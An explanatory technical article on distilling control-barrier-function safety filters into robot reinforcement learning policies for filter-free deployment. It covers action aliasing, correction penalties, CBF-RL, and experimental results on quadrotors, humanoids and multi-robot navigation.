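# Distilling safety-filter corrections into a standalone reinforcement learning policy

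## Safety filters and what they hide from the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, the training program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the controller so that it collects more reward in the long run. The errors can damage physical machines. A wheeled robot that learns to cross a room this way will drive into the furniture, and a quadrotor may be destroyed in a crash. A common remedy is a safety filter, which checks each action before the machine executes it and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

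Filters generally stay in place after training. Some researchers would rather remove them, and have developed ways to train the controller to respect the filter's limits on its own. This is called distillation, and running the trained controller alone is called filter-free deployment. The methods include penalizing the gap between the controller's proposed action and the one the filter returns, imitating the filter's corrections, and passing gradients through the filter. With all of these methods, the filter keeps the machine away from dangerous states during training, so the controller has little or no experience of them, and researchers still have to show that it behaves safely there. Most of the evidence comes from simulated navigation and control tasks, with some tests on humanoid robots and small quadrotors.

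### Policy, critic and replay buffer

In reinforcement learning, the controller is called a policy. It is a function, in practice nearly always a neural network, that maps the state of the system (the robot's position and speed, the positions of obstacles) to an action such as a velocity command. With a safety filter, each step involves two actions. The policy outputs a *proposed action*, and the filter returns a *corrected action*, which the robot executes. The two are equal if the proposed action is already safe.

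Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. Given a state and an action, the critic estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes that action and then follows its current policy, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) describes the standard update for a policy that returns one definite action per state. The algorithm finds the direction in which a small change of action would raise the critic's estimate and shifts the policy's output that way. The update uses only the critic's slope, so where the critic is level in some direction, the policy gets no push in that direction, no matter how bad the actions there are.

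Both networks learn from a replay buffer, in which each entry records one step: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. When a safety filter corrects the policy's action, the entry can store the proposed action, the corrected one, or both. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) store both in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, where they train small teams of robots to cross a shared space.

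### The barrier condition and the filter

The filters that matter most here use a barrier function, usually written h, that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set. For a robot among obstacles, the natural choice for h is a distance. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) test their method, *CBF-RL*, on a humanoid robot. They set h to the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle or wall, so h = 0 means contact. Gadipudi and colleagues subtract a margin from the distance (7.5 cm for obstacles in their simplest setting), so that h reaches zero slightly before contact and a small violation does no damage.

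A robot can be inside the safe set at this instant and still be about to leave it. For that reason *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference on the subject, defines safety as invariance: a system is safe with respect to a set if, having started in the set, it never leaves. A filter therefore needs a rule about motion as well as position. The usual rule is the control barrier function condition, or CBF condition:

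dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number called the gain. The condition lets h fall no faster than α times its current value, so the limit is loose far from an obstacle and tightens as the robot approaches, until at the boundary h may not fall at all. If h falls as fast as the condition allows, it shrinks exponentially towards zero without crossing it. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action meets the condition (the full definition also has a few smoothness requirements). *Control Barrier Functions* shows, as its main result, that if such a function exists, a controller can keep the system safe.

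For a robot whose action u is its velocity, dh/dt is the dot product ∇h·u, where ∇h is the gradient of h, the direction in which h grows fastest. For a distance, that direction points straight away from the obstacle. The condition has become a linear inequality in u, and this is what makes the filter practical. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built such inequalities into a quadratic program, meaning an optimisation problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and demonstrated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. As a safety filter the program reads:

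minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² over u, subject to ∇h·u ≥ −αh

Among all the actions that satisfy the condition, the program picks the one closest to the proposal u_prop. When there is only one constraint, the answer has a closed form. Yang and colleagues use it because they simulate 4,096 robots in parallel, and a numerical solver at every step of every simulation would slow training down. Writing a for ∇h and b for −αh:

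u_corr = u_prop, if a·u_prop ≥ b

u_corr = u_prop + (b − a·u_prop) a / ‖a‖², otherwise

b − a·u_prop is the amount by which the proposal misses the condition. Gadipudi and colleagues call this shortfall the CBF residual when the action comes from a policy running without its filter, and they count it as zero when the action satisfies the condition. The formula adds just enough motion along a to make up the shortfall and leaves the rest of the proposal unchanged.

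For example, a point robot moves on a plane, and its action is its velocity in metres per second, written (rightward, upward). A flat-sided obstacle is 0.5 m to its right, so h = 0.5, and the gain α is 2 per second. Moving right shrinks h, so the gradient is (−1, 0). The condition therefore limits rightward speed to 2 × 0.5 = 1 m/s. It doesn't limit upward speed, because moving up doesn't change the distance to the obstacle.

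If the policy proposes (2, 0.3), then a·u_prop is −2 and b is −1, so the proposal misses the condition by 1. The formula adds 1 × (−1, 0), and the robot executes (1, 0.3). If the policy instead proposes (5, 0.3), the shortfall is 4, the formula adds 4 × (−1, 0), and the robot again executes (1, 0.3).

| Proposed action | Executed with the filter | Shortfall against the CBF condition | Time until contact if the robot holds the proposal, unfiltered |
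|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0 | 1 s |
| (1, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | 0 | 0.5 s |
| (2, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | 1 m/s | 0.25 s |
| (5, 0.3) | (1, 0.3) | 4 m/s | 0.1 s |

In the second row, a rightward speed of 1 m/s is acceptable at a distance of 0.5 m, yet a robot that held that speed would hit the obstacle half a second later. The filter prevents this by running again at every step with the new distance. With a control step of 0.05 s, the value that Gadipudi and colleagues use, a robot moving at the limit closes from 0.5 m to 0.45 m in one step, and the limit drops to 0.9 m/s. The robot keeps at least 90% of the remaining distance at each step, so if it continues at the limit, it is still about 6 cm from the obstacle after a full second.

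The CBF condition constrains an instantaneous rate, but a simulator or digital controller moves in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues prove that in that setting h stays above the decaying curve minus an error term that shrinks with the time step. For distance barriers, Gadipudi and colleagues remove the error term. Distance to a point, a disc or a wall is a convex function of position, so a straight move never lowers h by more than the gradient predicts, and the discrete bound holds without error as long as α times the time step is at most one.

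The gain deserves some scrutiny because it determines which proposals count as unsafe. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats it as a tunable parameter for discrete-time systems, where a number s between 0 and 1 sets the share of h that the system may use up in one step. At s = 1 the filter only checks that the next state is still in the safe set. As s approaches 0, it intervenes early and damps every approach. In the example, s is 0.1 (the gain of 2 times the step of 0.05 s). With s = 1 the filter would let the robot head for the obstacle at 10 m/s, and with a gain of only 4 the proposal (2, 0.3) would already pass unchanged. An "unsafe" proposal is therefore one that violates the CBF condition at the chosen gain, whether or not it would lead to a crash.

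The filter's program can also have no solution. This never happens inside the safe set if the robot commands its velocity, because it can always stop, but a robot that commands its acceleration needs distance to brake. With the limits that Gadipudi and colleagues set in simulation (a top speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of at most 6 m/s² along each axis), a robot moving at full speed along one axis needs a third of a metre to stop. If it is 0.2 m from a wall, h is still positive but no allowed action can prevent a collision. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that these programs may become infeasible when safety constraints conflict with actuator limits, and they derive tests for where that happens in linear systems. Gadipudi and colleagues adopt a cruder remedy. They use a second-order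 version of the condition, which takes speed into account, and add a slack variable that lets the program violate a constraint for a large penalty. The program then always returns an action, but that action may violate the constraint.

Filters can also work without barrier functions. A predictive safety filter simulates the system forward from the proposed action, or plans a short trajectory, and allows the action only if a safe continuation exists. A discrete shield does something similar with a simplified, finite-state model of the system, blocking actions that could lead to a forbidden state. Some filters hand control to a separate fallback policy whenever they reject an action, instead of looking for the nearest safe one.

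### Two proposals, one outcome

In the example, the proposals (2, 0.3) and (5, 0.3) both become (1, 0.3), so the robot makes the same move, collects the same reward and arrives in the same next state. Their entries in the replay buffer would differ only in the recorded proposal. Markgraf and colleagues use the term action aliasing for this mapping of many unsafe proposals to one corrected action. With a filter that picks the nearest safe action, the aliased proposals lie outward from the corrected action, perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions. Here, these are all proposals (v, 0.3) with v greater than 1.

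Markgraf and colleagues prove that the critic's correct value is the same for all the aliased proposals. They call this the flat-lining critic. At rightward speeds above 1 m/s, the critic's slope in the rightward direction is zero. The policy update uses only the slope, so a policy that has drifted to proposing 5 m/s gets no push back towards 1 m/s. It can still learn whether to go up or down, because the filter does not alter changes in the upward speed.

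The problem is worse in corners. If a second obstacle 0.1 m above the robot limits its upward speed to 0.2 m/s, the filter changes (2, 0.3), (5, 0.3) and (3, 4) all to (1, 0.2), and the critic is flat in both directions. A filter that hands control to a fallback policy hides even more, because it replaces every rejected proposal in a given state with the same action.

Markgraf and colleagues show the effect in an experiment on balancing a simulated quadrotor. They fix one state, train a critic for it on random actions, and then improve a single action with 50 gradient steps on the critic. Without a filter, the action moves to the best one, which is safe. With the filter, it settles outside the safe set, and the filter's correction is not the best safe action. The experiment is deliberately simple, with one state and a task where the best action is also the safest, but it isolates the mechanism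 well.

It is less certain how much this hurts in practice. The proof concerns a perfectly accurate critic, and Markgraf and colleagues point out that an imperfect one may soften the problem, since a neural network fitted to scattered data will rarely be exactly level. The error could presumably also make the problem worse. If the robot earns more reward the faster it heads right, up to 1 m/s, a smooth network might well continue that rise beyond 1 m/s, where the true values are flat, and so push the proposals outward. Gadipudi and colleagues do describe unsafe proposals as *overvalued*, and their policies trained with soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm of this family, collided in 98% of episodes once the filter was removed.

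The critic's estimates are correct while the filter is running, when a proposal of 5 m/s is as good as one of 1 m/s. They become wrong once the filter is removed, because the 5 m/s proposal then causes a collision a tenth of a second later.

### States that never enter the buffer

Aliasing affects states that the robot visits in training, but the filter also keeps the robot from visiting some states at all. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if robots command their velocity and start in the safe set, the filtered system stays in the safe set at every step. They note that the replay buffer therefore contains no collisions. Their reward function subtracts 30 points for hitting an obstacle or another robot and 10 for hitting a wall, but under the filter the robots never incur these penalties, so the training data contain no examples of them.

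Yang and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem for reinforcement learning in general. When collisions are rare, the policy seldom experiences the consequences of unsafe actions, and training becomes slow and unstable. With a working filter, the policy never experiences those consequences.

Filtered training leaves out crashes and the states just before them, from which a good controller would still brake or swerve. In the running example, a filtered robot heading straight for the obstacle takes 22 steps, a little over a second, to come within 5 cm of it, and by then it is moving very slowly. An unfiltered robot at 2 m/s gets there in five steps. The difference is greater for robots that command acceleration, because speed is part of their state. Filtered training hardly ever produces a state such as "20 cm from the wall and approaching at 2 m/s", but a robot without a filter can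 coast into it.

The two gaps make each other worse. Gadipudi and colleagues prove, again for velocity commands, that if the policy's proposals satisfy every constraint along the filtered trajectory, the robot follows exactly the same path without the filter. The paths can separate only at a step where the filter would have intervened. Action aliasing makes such a step likely, because nothing in training discouraged the violating proposal. Right after that step, the robot may enter states missing from the buffer, where the policy must extrapolate from gentler situations.

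### A policy for a world that contains the filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts this more cleanly by defining a *filtered* version of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and a rule giving the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. In the filtered version, the states are those from which safety is still possible, and the reward and next state depend on the filter's output instead of the agent's proposed action. The paper calls the result a "bubble-wrapped" environment, in which the agent can propose any action.

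Seen this way, training behind a filter is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it solves the filtered problem, but that problem has many equally good solutions. A policy that proposes 1 m/s towards the obstacle earns the same reward as one that proposes 5 m/s, so an algorithm that optimizes only reward has no reason to prefer the first. When deployed without the filter, the first policy performs excellently and the second crashes.

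Some designers accept this and plan for it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on robot policies meant to be hard for an opponent to exploit, deploys each policy with the filter it trained with and calls this critical to the method. The policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. Such a policy does become somewhat cautious, since an override that spoils the robot's plan reduces its reward. But an override that doesn't reduce reward gives the policy no reason to change, as with (5, 0.3) in the example.

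A mismatch can also arise when a policy is trained without a filter and then deployed with one. Oh and colleagues cite studies in which controllers that took no account of the filter kept proposing forbidden actions and triggering overrides, which caused oscillating or "chattering" motion.

### Reasons for taking the filter out

Why not leave the filter where it is, then? Researchers give three kinds of reason, and they are not equally strong.

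Computation is the most commonly cited drawback of safety filters. For one robot and one constraint, the filter is a line of arithmetic. In a team, each pair of robots adds a constraint that involves both of their actions, so the filter has to solve for the whole team at once. Three robots make 3 pairs and twenty make 190, and obstacles and walls add more constraints. Gadipudi and colleagues found that solving the joint program on a single processor thread takes 0.3 ms for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty, about a third of the 50 ms available per control step. This excludes the time to collect every robot's state in one place. Their distilled policy takes 0.6 ms per robot at any team size.

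With three robots, the filter takes less computation than the policy it corrects, so computation becomes a reason to remove the filter only as the team grows. A filter's run-time computation can also be reduced without removing it. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to produce the correction directly, so the deployed system needs no optimisation at run time, only one pass through the policy and one through the filter. On a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk while keeping clear of a protected region, the filtered policy achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward that an unfiltered policy earned. They note that the learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem they prove for the perfect filter gives no guarantee for the deployed controller.

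The second reason is that the filter may need information that is unavailable at deployment. Suppose the obstacle in the running example is a second robot, with the same distance margin of 0.5 m and gain of 2, so that the two may approach each other at no more than 1 m/s. The first robot proposes 2 m/s to the right. If the second proposes to stand still, the joint filter gives the first robot 1.5 m/s and makes the second back away at 0.5 m/s. If the second proposes 2 m/s towards the first, both get 0.5 m/s. The first robot's correct speed therefore depends on what the other robot's policy proposes, which a distance sensor can't measure. A central computer or constant radio contact could supply that information, but robots that rely on their own sensors don't have it. This problem is specific to the joint filter because, as Gadipudi and colleagues acknowledge, there are decentralised filters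 that split each pairwise constraint between the two robots.

A single robot can have even less of the information a filter needs. Yang and colleagues train a humanoid to climb stairs using a barrier function h, which measures the distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. The riser's position is available in simulation, but the real robot climbs by sensing only its own joints, not the terrain, so it cannot compute h for a filter.

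The third reason is noise. Yang and colleagues argue that noisy state estimation on real robots hinders onboard filters, and that a policy can learn to map noisy observations to safe actions. In the example, a filter that estimates the distance as 0.6 m when it is really 0.5 m allows 1.2 m/s, and if the estimate jitters by 10 cm either way between steps, the speed limit jumps between 0.8 and 1.2 m/s. A policy without a filter gets the same noisy sensor data, but it may cope better because it trained on noisy inputs and can use several past observations (five, on this humanoid), whereas the filter formula uses only the current estimate. A larger safety margin in the filter would also address part of the problem.

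### The argument for leaving it in

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not reduce performance, which greatly weakens the once-common argument that filters cap what a policy can achieve by restricting exploration during training. They consider a *perfect* filter, which replaces an action with a safe one only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which safety can be maintained forever. They assume that such a filter exists, that training starts inside that set, that rewards are bounded and that the rules of the environment do not change over time. Under these assumptions, the system stays safe throughout training whatever the algorithm does, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. A policy that is optimal in the filtered problem and runs through the same filter earns as much as the best policy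 that never violates safety.

The best reward a policy can earn with a perfect filter equals the best reward a safe policy can earn without one. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with or without it. Conversely, any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

The experiments use Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a small car that either drives to a goal among pillars or circles as fast as possible inside a walled square. Oh and colleagues tested two filters, each with five random seeds. The first simulates what would follow each proposed action and accepts the action only if its fallback policy could then bring the car to a safe stop. There were no violations during training with this filter in either task. The second relies on a learned estimate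 of which states are safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with the two unfiltered baselines. The filtered policies matched or exceeded the rewards of those baselines. In the circling task, training was much faster with the first filter, probably because the car wasted less time at the walls.

None of this carries over in full to the filters that people distil. The theorem concerns performance in the limit of sufficient training and requires a filter that intervenes as late as possible. The filter in the running example is much stricter. If the robot starts half a metre from the obstacle and moves at 2 m/s for a twentieth of a second, it is still 40 cm away and able to stop, so a perfect filter would allow (2, 0.3). With a gain of 2, the filter may reduce reward compared with the best safe policy, and the theorem doesn't bound the loss. Perfect filters are also hard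 to compute. Oh and colleagues note that the exact computation does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, whereas their test environment has more than forty observation dimensions. Their violation-free filter also needs extra computation, because it has to simulate the car's future at every step.

Even so, the result means that lost performance is no longer an argument in principle against their practical advice, which is to train with the most permissive filter available and deploy with the same one. The remaining reasons to depart from that advice are computation and sensing, and how much they matter depends on the machine. A single robot that knows its position well and has one or two barrier constraints gains almost nothing from running without its filter, and it loses the only component that enforces the limit in states the policy has never encountered. But the filter that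 made training safe cannot run as designed on twenty robots with no central computer, or on a humanoid on stairs it cannot see.

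## Penalising the gap between proposed and corrected actions

A policy that will run without the filter has to learn that proposing 1 m/s towards the obstacle is better than proposing 5 m/s, which filtered training does not teach. The simplest way to teach this is to penalise the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. The filter already computes the corrected action, so finding this distance takes almost no extra computation, and it is zero whenever the filter makes no correction.

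The usual price is the squared distance. With u for the proposed action, Φ(u) for the corrected one and w for a weight that the designer chooses:

penalty = w ‖u − Φ(u)‖²

In the running example, where the filter limits rightward speed to 1 m/s, the penalty is w for the proposal (2, 0.3) and 16w for (5, 0.3). Some designers instead apply a constant penalty whenever the filter intervenes. This makes proposals beyond the limit worse than those within it, but all by the same amount, so the critic's value is still flat above 1 m/s, only lower. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried several penalties on a small quadrotor and got their best results with the squared distance.

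The penalty can go into the reward, where the critic adds it up over all future steps, or into the policy's training loss, where it covers only the current step.

### A charge in the reward

Subtracting the penalty from the reward leaves the learning algorithm as it was. The critic learns to predict the penalty in the same way as any other part of the reward. Markgraf and colleagues write the result as a difference of two long-run sums:

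Q(x, u) = Q_task(x, u) − Q_pen(x, u)

x is the state, Q_task is the discounted future task reward, and Q_pen is the discounted future penalties. Q_task is still flat across the aliased proposals, but Q_pen varies. At (5, 0.3) the immediate penalty rises at a rate of 8w per metre per second, so the critic's gradient now pushes the policy towards the limit.

Q_pen also includes penalties for future corrections. Suppose the policy proposes 1 m/s to the right at every distance from the obstacle. At half a metre the filter accepts this and the penalty is zero. One control step later the limit is 0.9 m/s, so the filter reduces the proposed speed by 0.1 m/s, and at the step after that it reduces it by 0.19 m/s. Q_pen at half a metre includes the penalties for both corrections, so the policy can lower it by slowing down in time or by taking a route that needs less correction.

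In principle, the penalty doesn't change the best achievable total reward. For any policy, there is another that directly proposes the actions the filter would have returned. Under that policy the robot moves exactly as before, so it receives the same task reward and no penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make much the same argument, but add that in practice the penalty's weight affects behaviour and nothing guarantees that the trained policy always proposes safe actions.

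One reason is exploration noise. Many algorithms sample each training action at random around a mean. If the mean is exactly at the limit of 1 m/s and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, half of the samples exceed the limit and the average squared gap is 0.02. The robot therefore receives an average penalty of 0.02w for each step at the limit, which it can avoid only by driving slower than the filter requires or by staying away from obstacles. If w is large, avoiding the penalty may increase the return more than reaching the goal quickly would.

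### The same charge in the policy loss

The alternative leaves the reward unchanged. For each state in a training batch, the program computes the policy's proposed action, runs the filter on it, and adjusts the policy, without using the critic, to shrink the squared gap between the proposed and corrected actions.

This looks as if it requires differentiating through the filter. Write D for the matrix of derivatives of Φ, which records how the corrected action shifts when the proposal shifts. The chain rule gives

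∇‖u − Φ(u)‖² = 2(u − Φ(u)) − 2Dᵀ(u − Φ(u))

The second term vanishes if the filter returns the closest point of a convex set, as the quadratic program does. Because of action aliasing, moving the proposal along the vector u − Φ(u) leaves the corrected action where it is. D therefore sends that vector to zero, and since D is symmetric for a projection of this kind, so does Dᵀ. What remains is

∇‖u − Φ(u)‖² = 2(u − Φ(u))

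The formula holds even where Φ has a kink and D does not exist, because the squared distance to a convex set is differentiable everywhere. In the example, a proposal (v, 0.3) beyond the limit has a squared gap of (v − 1)². The derivative of this with respect to v at 5 m/s is 8, twice the gap of 4.

So nobody has to differentiate the filter. The program can take the corrected action, freeze it as a constant target and fit the policy to it by least squares, and it will get the same gradient. A per-step penalty on the gap is a regression of the policy onto its own corrected actions. (Convexity matters here. If the robot may pass a pillar on the left or the right but not drive straight at it, the closest safe action can jump from one side to the other after a tiny change in the proposal, and the target jumps with it.)

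The penalty's gradient shrinks with the gap and is zero at the boundary. If each update moves the proposal by a tenth of the gradient, it removes a fifth of the gap. A gap of 4 m/s becomes 3.2, then 2.56, and after ten updates about 0.43. The proposal approaches the limit from the unsafe side without crossing it. Any outward gradient, for example from a critic whose estimate still rises with speed at the limit, will keep the proposal further out. If the estimate rises by g for each extra metre per second, the proposal settles where g equals the slope of the penalty, 2w times the gap, so the remaining gap is g/(2w). A larger weight w makes this gap smaller but never removes it. The same holds for a squared penalty in the reward.

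Markgraf and colleagues call the per-step loss "myopic", and they illustrate the difference with a single state of a navigation task in which they apply 50 updates to one action. With the penalty in the reward, the action moves towards the best safe action, which lies inside the safe set. With the per-step loss it reaches the boundary and stops. (They propose a middle way, a second critic that learns only the long-run penalties.)

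Stopping at the boundary does no harm if the best action lies there. Markgraf and colleagues trained on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point robot past obstacles to a goal, and holding an indoor temperature while keeping the electricity bill down. In the obstacle task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, the per-step loss did better than the second critic's long-run penalties. The second critic did better in the other three tasks.

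On the pendulum, a larger weight in the reward could badly hurt performance, whereas the per-step loss worked about equally well at every weight tested, from 0.1 to 2. But the filters stayed in place in these experiments, so the results show how well the policies learn, not how safely they run without them.

### CBF-RL, step by step

Yang and colleagues designed CBF-RL so that the policy can be deployed without a filter. They train with both a filter and a penalty. They argue that a policy trained with only a filter may never learn the constraint, while using only a penalty lets the robot crash during training and is sensitive to how the penalty is weighted.

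At each training step, the policy proposes a velocity v, and the simulated robot executes v_corr, the output of the closed-form filter. The program also computes c = a·v − b, with a = ∇h and b = −αh as before, which is negative when the proposal breaks the barrier condition. It then adds the following to the task reward, multiplied by a weight:

min(c, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_corr‖² / σ²) − 1

The first part is the shortfall against the barrier condition, as a negative number. The second is 0 when the filter changes nothing and falls towards −1 as the gap grows, at a rate set by σ. Yang and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that makes a sampled action more likely when its outcome is better than the critic predicted for that state. Proposals that incur the penalty come out worse than predicted, so the policy makes them less often.

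With a single obstacle and a distance barrier, the shortfall equals the gap, so the two parts are easy to compare. The table gives the unweighted value of each part in the running example, with σ = 0.5 as in the navigation task. The last column shows how fast the total falls as the proposed speed rises.

| Proposed action | Shortfall part | Exponential part | Total | Fall per extra m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
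| (1.1, 0.3) | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.14 | 1.77 |
| (1.35, 0.3) | −0.35 | −0.39 | −0.74 | 2.72 |
| (2, 0.3) | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.98 | 1.15 |
| (5, 0.3) | −4.00 | −1.00 | −5.00 | 1.00 |

At (2, 0.3) and (5, 0.3) the exponential part has almost reached its floor of −1. It differs by only 0.02 between the two proposals, so on its own it would leave them nearly as aliased as before. The shortfall part distinguishes them because it adds one unit of penalty for every metre per second of gap, however large the gap is. Close to the limit, at a gap of 0.35 m/s, the exponential part is the steeper of the two, and this is where a nearly trained policy makes its errors.

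The squared penalty's slope shrinks to zero as the gap closes, but the linear part's slope stays constant. With the linear part, the proposed action therefore stays beyond the limit only if the critic's outward gradient exceeds the penalty weight.

In the navigation task the weight is 100, so proposing (2, 0.3) incurs a penalty of 198 points and proposing (5, 0.3) a penalty of 500. Progress towards the goal adds at most 20 points per step, at top speed, so no gain in speed could offset either penalty. Reaching the goal adds 1 point and hitting an obstacle subtracts 1, so the policy must learn about obstacles almost entirely from the barrier penalty.

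### How much each half contributes

Yang and colleagues tested the filter and the penalty on a point robot that commands its own velocity and has to reach a goal among obstacles, with the start, goal and obstacles placed at random. They trained one policy with both, one with only the penalty, one with only the filter and one with neither, then ran each in 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
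|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The third row shows most clearly the problem that distillation has to solve. The policy trained with only the filter did as well as any other while the filter was on. With the filter removed, it did almost 13 points worse than the policy trained without any safety method, which had at least experienced the consequences of its own collisions.

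The penalty repaired most but not all of this damage. The policy trained with both halves still failed in 7.3% of environments when it ran without the filter, compared with 1.0% when it ran with it.

It is harder to say what the filter adds to the penalty. The two policies trained with a penalty had success rates of 92.7% and 91.9%, a difference of 0.8 points. A success rate p measured over n independent episodes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is a little over 0.8 points for each policy and about 1.2 points for the difference, so the difference may well be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with a standard deviation of a fifth of its top speed, the rates were 91.7% and 87.6%. This difference of 4.1 points is about three times its standard error of about 1.4, so chance variation in the test environments is a poor explanation for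 it. But these standard errors don't cover variation between training runs. Training the same method again from a different random start usually gives a somewhat different policy, and Yang and colleagues report no spread over training runs.

The policies trained behind the filter also learned faster and did not violate the constraints during training, which these success rates don't measure. A violation in a simulator does no damage, so only the faster learning matters there. On a physical robot, the absence of violations would probably matter more than anything in the table.

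### The humanoid tests

Yang and colleagues also trained policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and ran them on the physical robot without a filter. The policy sets target positions for the 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. It's not practical to write a barrier condition for all 12 joints together, so the barrier applies to a simplified model. For obstacles, the model is the velocity of the whole body across the floor, and for stairs, it is the forward motion of the swinging foot.

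In the obstacle test, the robot located obstacles with a depth camera and treated them as cylinders. The velocity command steered it straight at them, and the robot changed its velocity to avoid them. On the stairs, the robot could not see the risers, so their position could influence it only through training. The training program used that position to compute the penalty and gave the critic a height map of a patch of ground one metre by one and a half. The policy had to determine from the robot's joints when to lift its feet and how high. An advantage of putting the penalty in the reward is that the reward can use information that is unavailable after training.

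The robot climbed wooden-pallet stairs with 14 cm risers and outdoor concrete stairs with 14 and 15 cm risers. The hardest test was an indoor flight with 30 cm risers. A policy trained without the barrier terms caught its foot on the riser and stumbled, but the CBF-RL policy climbed up and down.

Yang and colleagues don't report the number of attempts or the success rate for the physical robot, so the tests show that such a policy can work on hardware but not how often it fails. The stair policy also had a modified reward for lifting its feet, tied to the height of the next stair, and a penalty on the force on the swinging foot. Both would help on a high riser with or without a barrier function, so they may explain some of the success on the 30 cm stairs.

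### Choosing the weight

A penalty weight that suits one task is a poor guide for another, because the squared gap depends on the units of the action. Expressing speeds in centimetres per second instead of metres per second multiplies the squared gap by 10,000. A designer has to find the weight by trial, and how to test it depends on whether the filter will remain in use after training.

The evidence for this comes from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who wanted good performance with the filter running and so kept it on for their main evaluations. They simulated a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, flying a figure-eight in five seconds with a predictive filter that plans 20 steps ahead. The allowed region was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the limits. Each of the 250 steps earned up to one point for staying near the path. They trained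 with PPO behind the filter, always starting from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan, and penalised the squared gap between proposed and corrected actions at four weights. Each result averages five training runs and 100 starting positions.

| Weight on the squared gap | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
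| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, all four penalty weights give similar returns, and a weight of 1 gives the highest. But the policy trained at that weight loses 85% of its return without the filter. At a weight of 10, the average return is the same with and without the filter, and less than 2% below the best filtered result. Some unfiltered flights still go badly, since the spread of returns is more than three times as large without the filter (±50) as with it (±14). At a weight of 100, the unfiltered flights are more consistent, but the return is about 6% below the best.

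A high return also does not guarantee safe flight. Without the filter, every policy broke the constraints, though heavier penalties led to fewer violations. The task is a severe test because the reference path runs outside the allowed region and the reward function rewards the drone for following it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay in place even for policies trained with a correction penalty.

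The benefits carried over to a real Crazyflie, which flew a flat figure-eight twice in 15 seconds with the filter on. The policy trained with a correction penalty weight of 1 averaged 316 out of a possible 375 points over five flights, compared with 264 for a policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. A policy trained without a filter but with a fixed penalty for each constraint violation scored 312. The main difference between the two penalised policies was in training, where the one with the fixed penalty broke the constraints in 14% of steps, compared with 6% for the one with the correction penalty.

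### Several robots in one space

All the results so far concern one robot. Gadipudi and colleagues compared CBF-RL with their own method, which teaches the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. One or three simulated robots started on a circle and had to reach the opposite side without a filter, avoiding two or four obstacles. For robots that sense only their surroundings, the table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision and the percentage of robots that reached their goals. Each figure comes from three training runs with 100 episodes each.

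| Scene | Action | CBF-RL: collisions / goals | Imitation method: collisions / goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | velocity | 0.0 / 99.3 | 0.0 / 100 |
| 1 robot, 4 obstacles | acceleration | 2.7 / 99.0 | 0.0 / 100 |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | velocity | 5.7 / 37.7 | 0.0 / 100 |
| 3 robots, 2 obstacles | acceleration | 22.7 / 99.3 | 0.0 / 100 |
| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | velocity | 4.7 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 95.4 |
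| 3 robots, 4 obstacles | acceleration | 44.0 / 11.4 | 0.0 / 93.4 |

With a single robot, the two methods perform about equally, apart from a few collisions when the robot commands its acceleration. With three robots, two obstacles and acceleration commands, the robots trained with CBF-RL reach their goals but collide in almost a quarter of episodes. With four obstacles, they rarely reach their goals. When the robots can observe the whole scene instead, CBF-RL's multi-robot collision rates with acceleration commands are 23.7% with two obstacles and 67.3% with four, and the imitation method has collisions in 7 to 8% of episodes with four obstacles.

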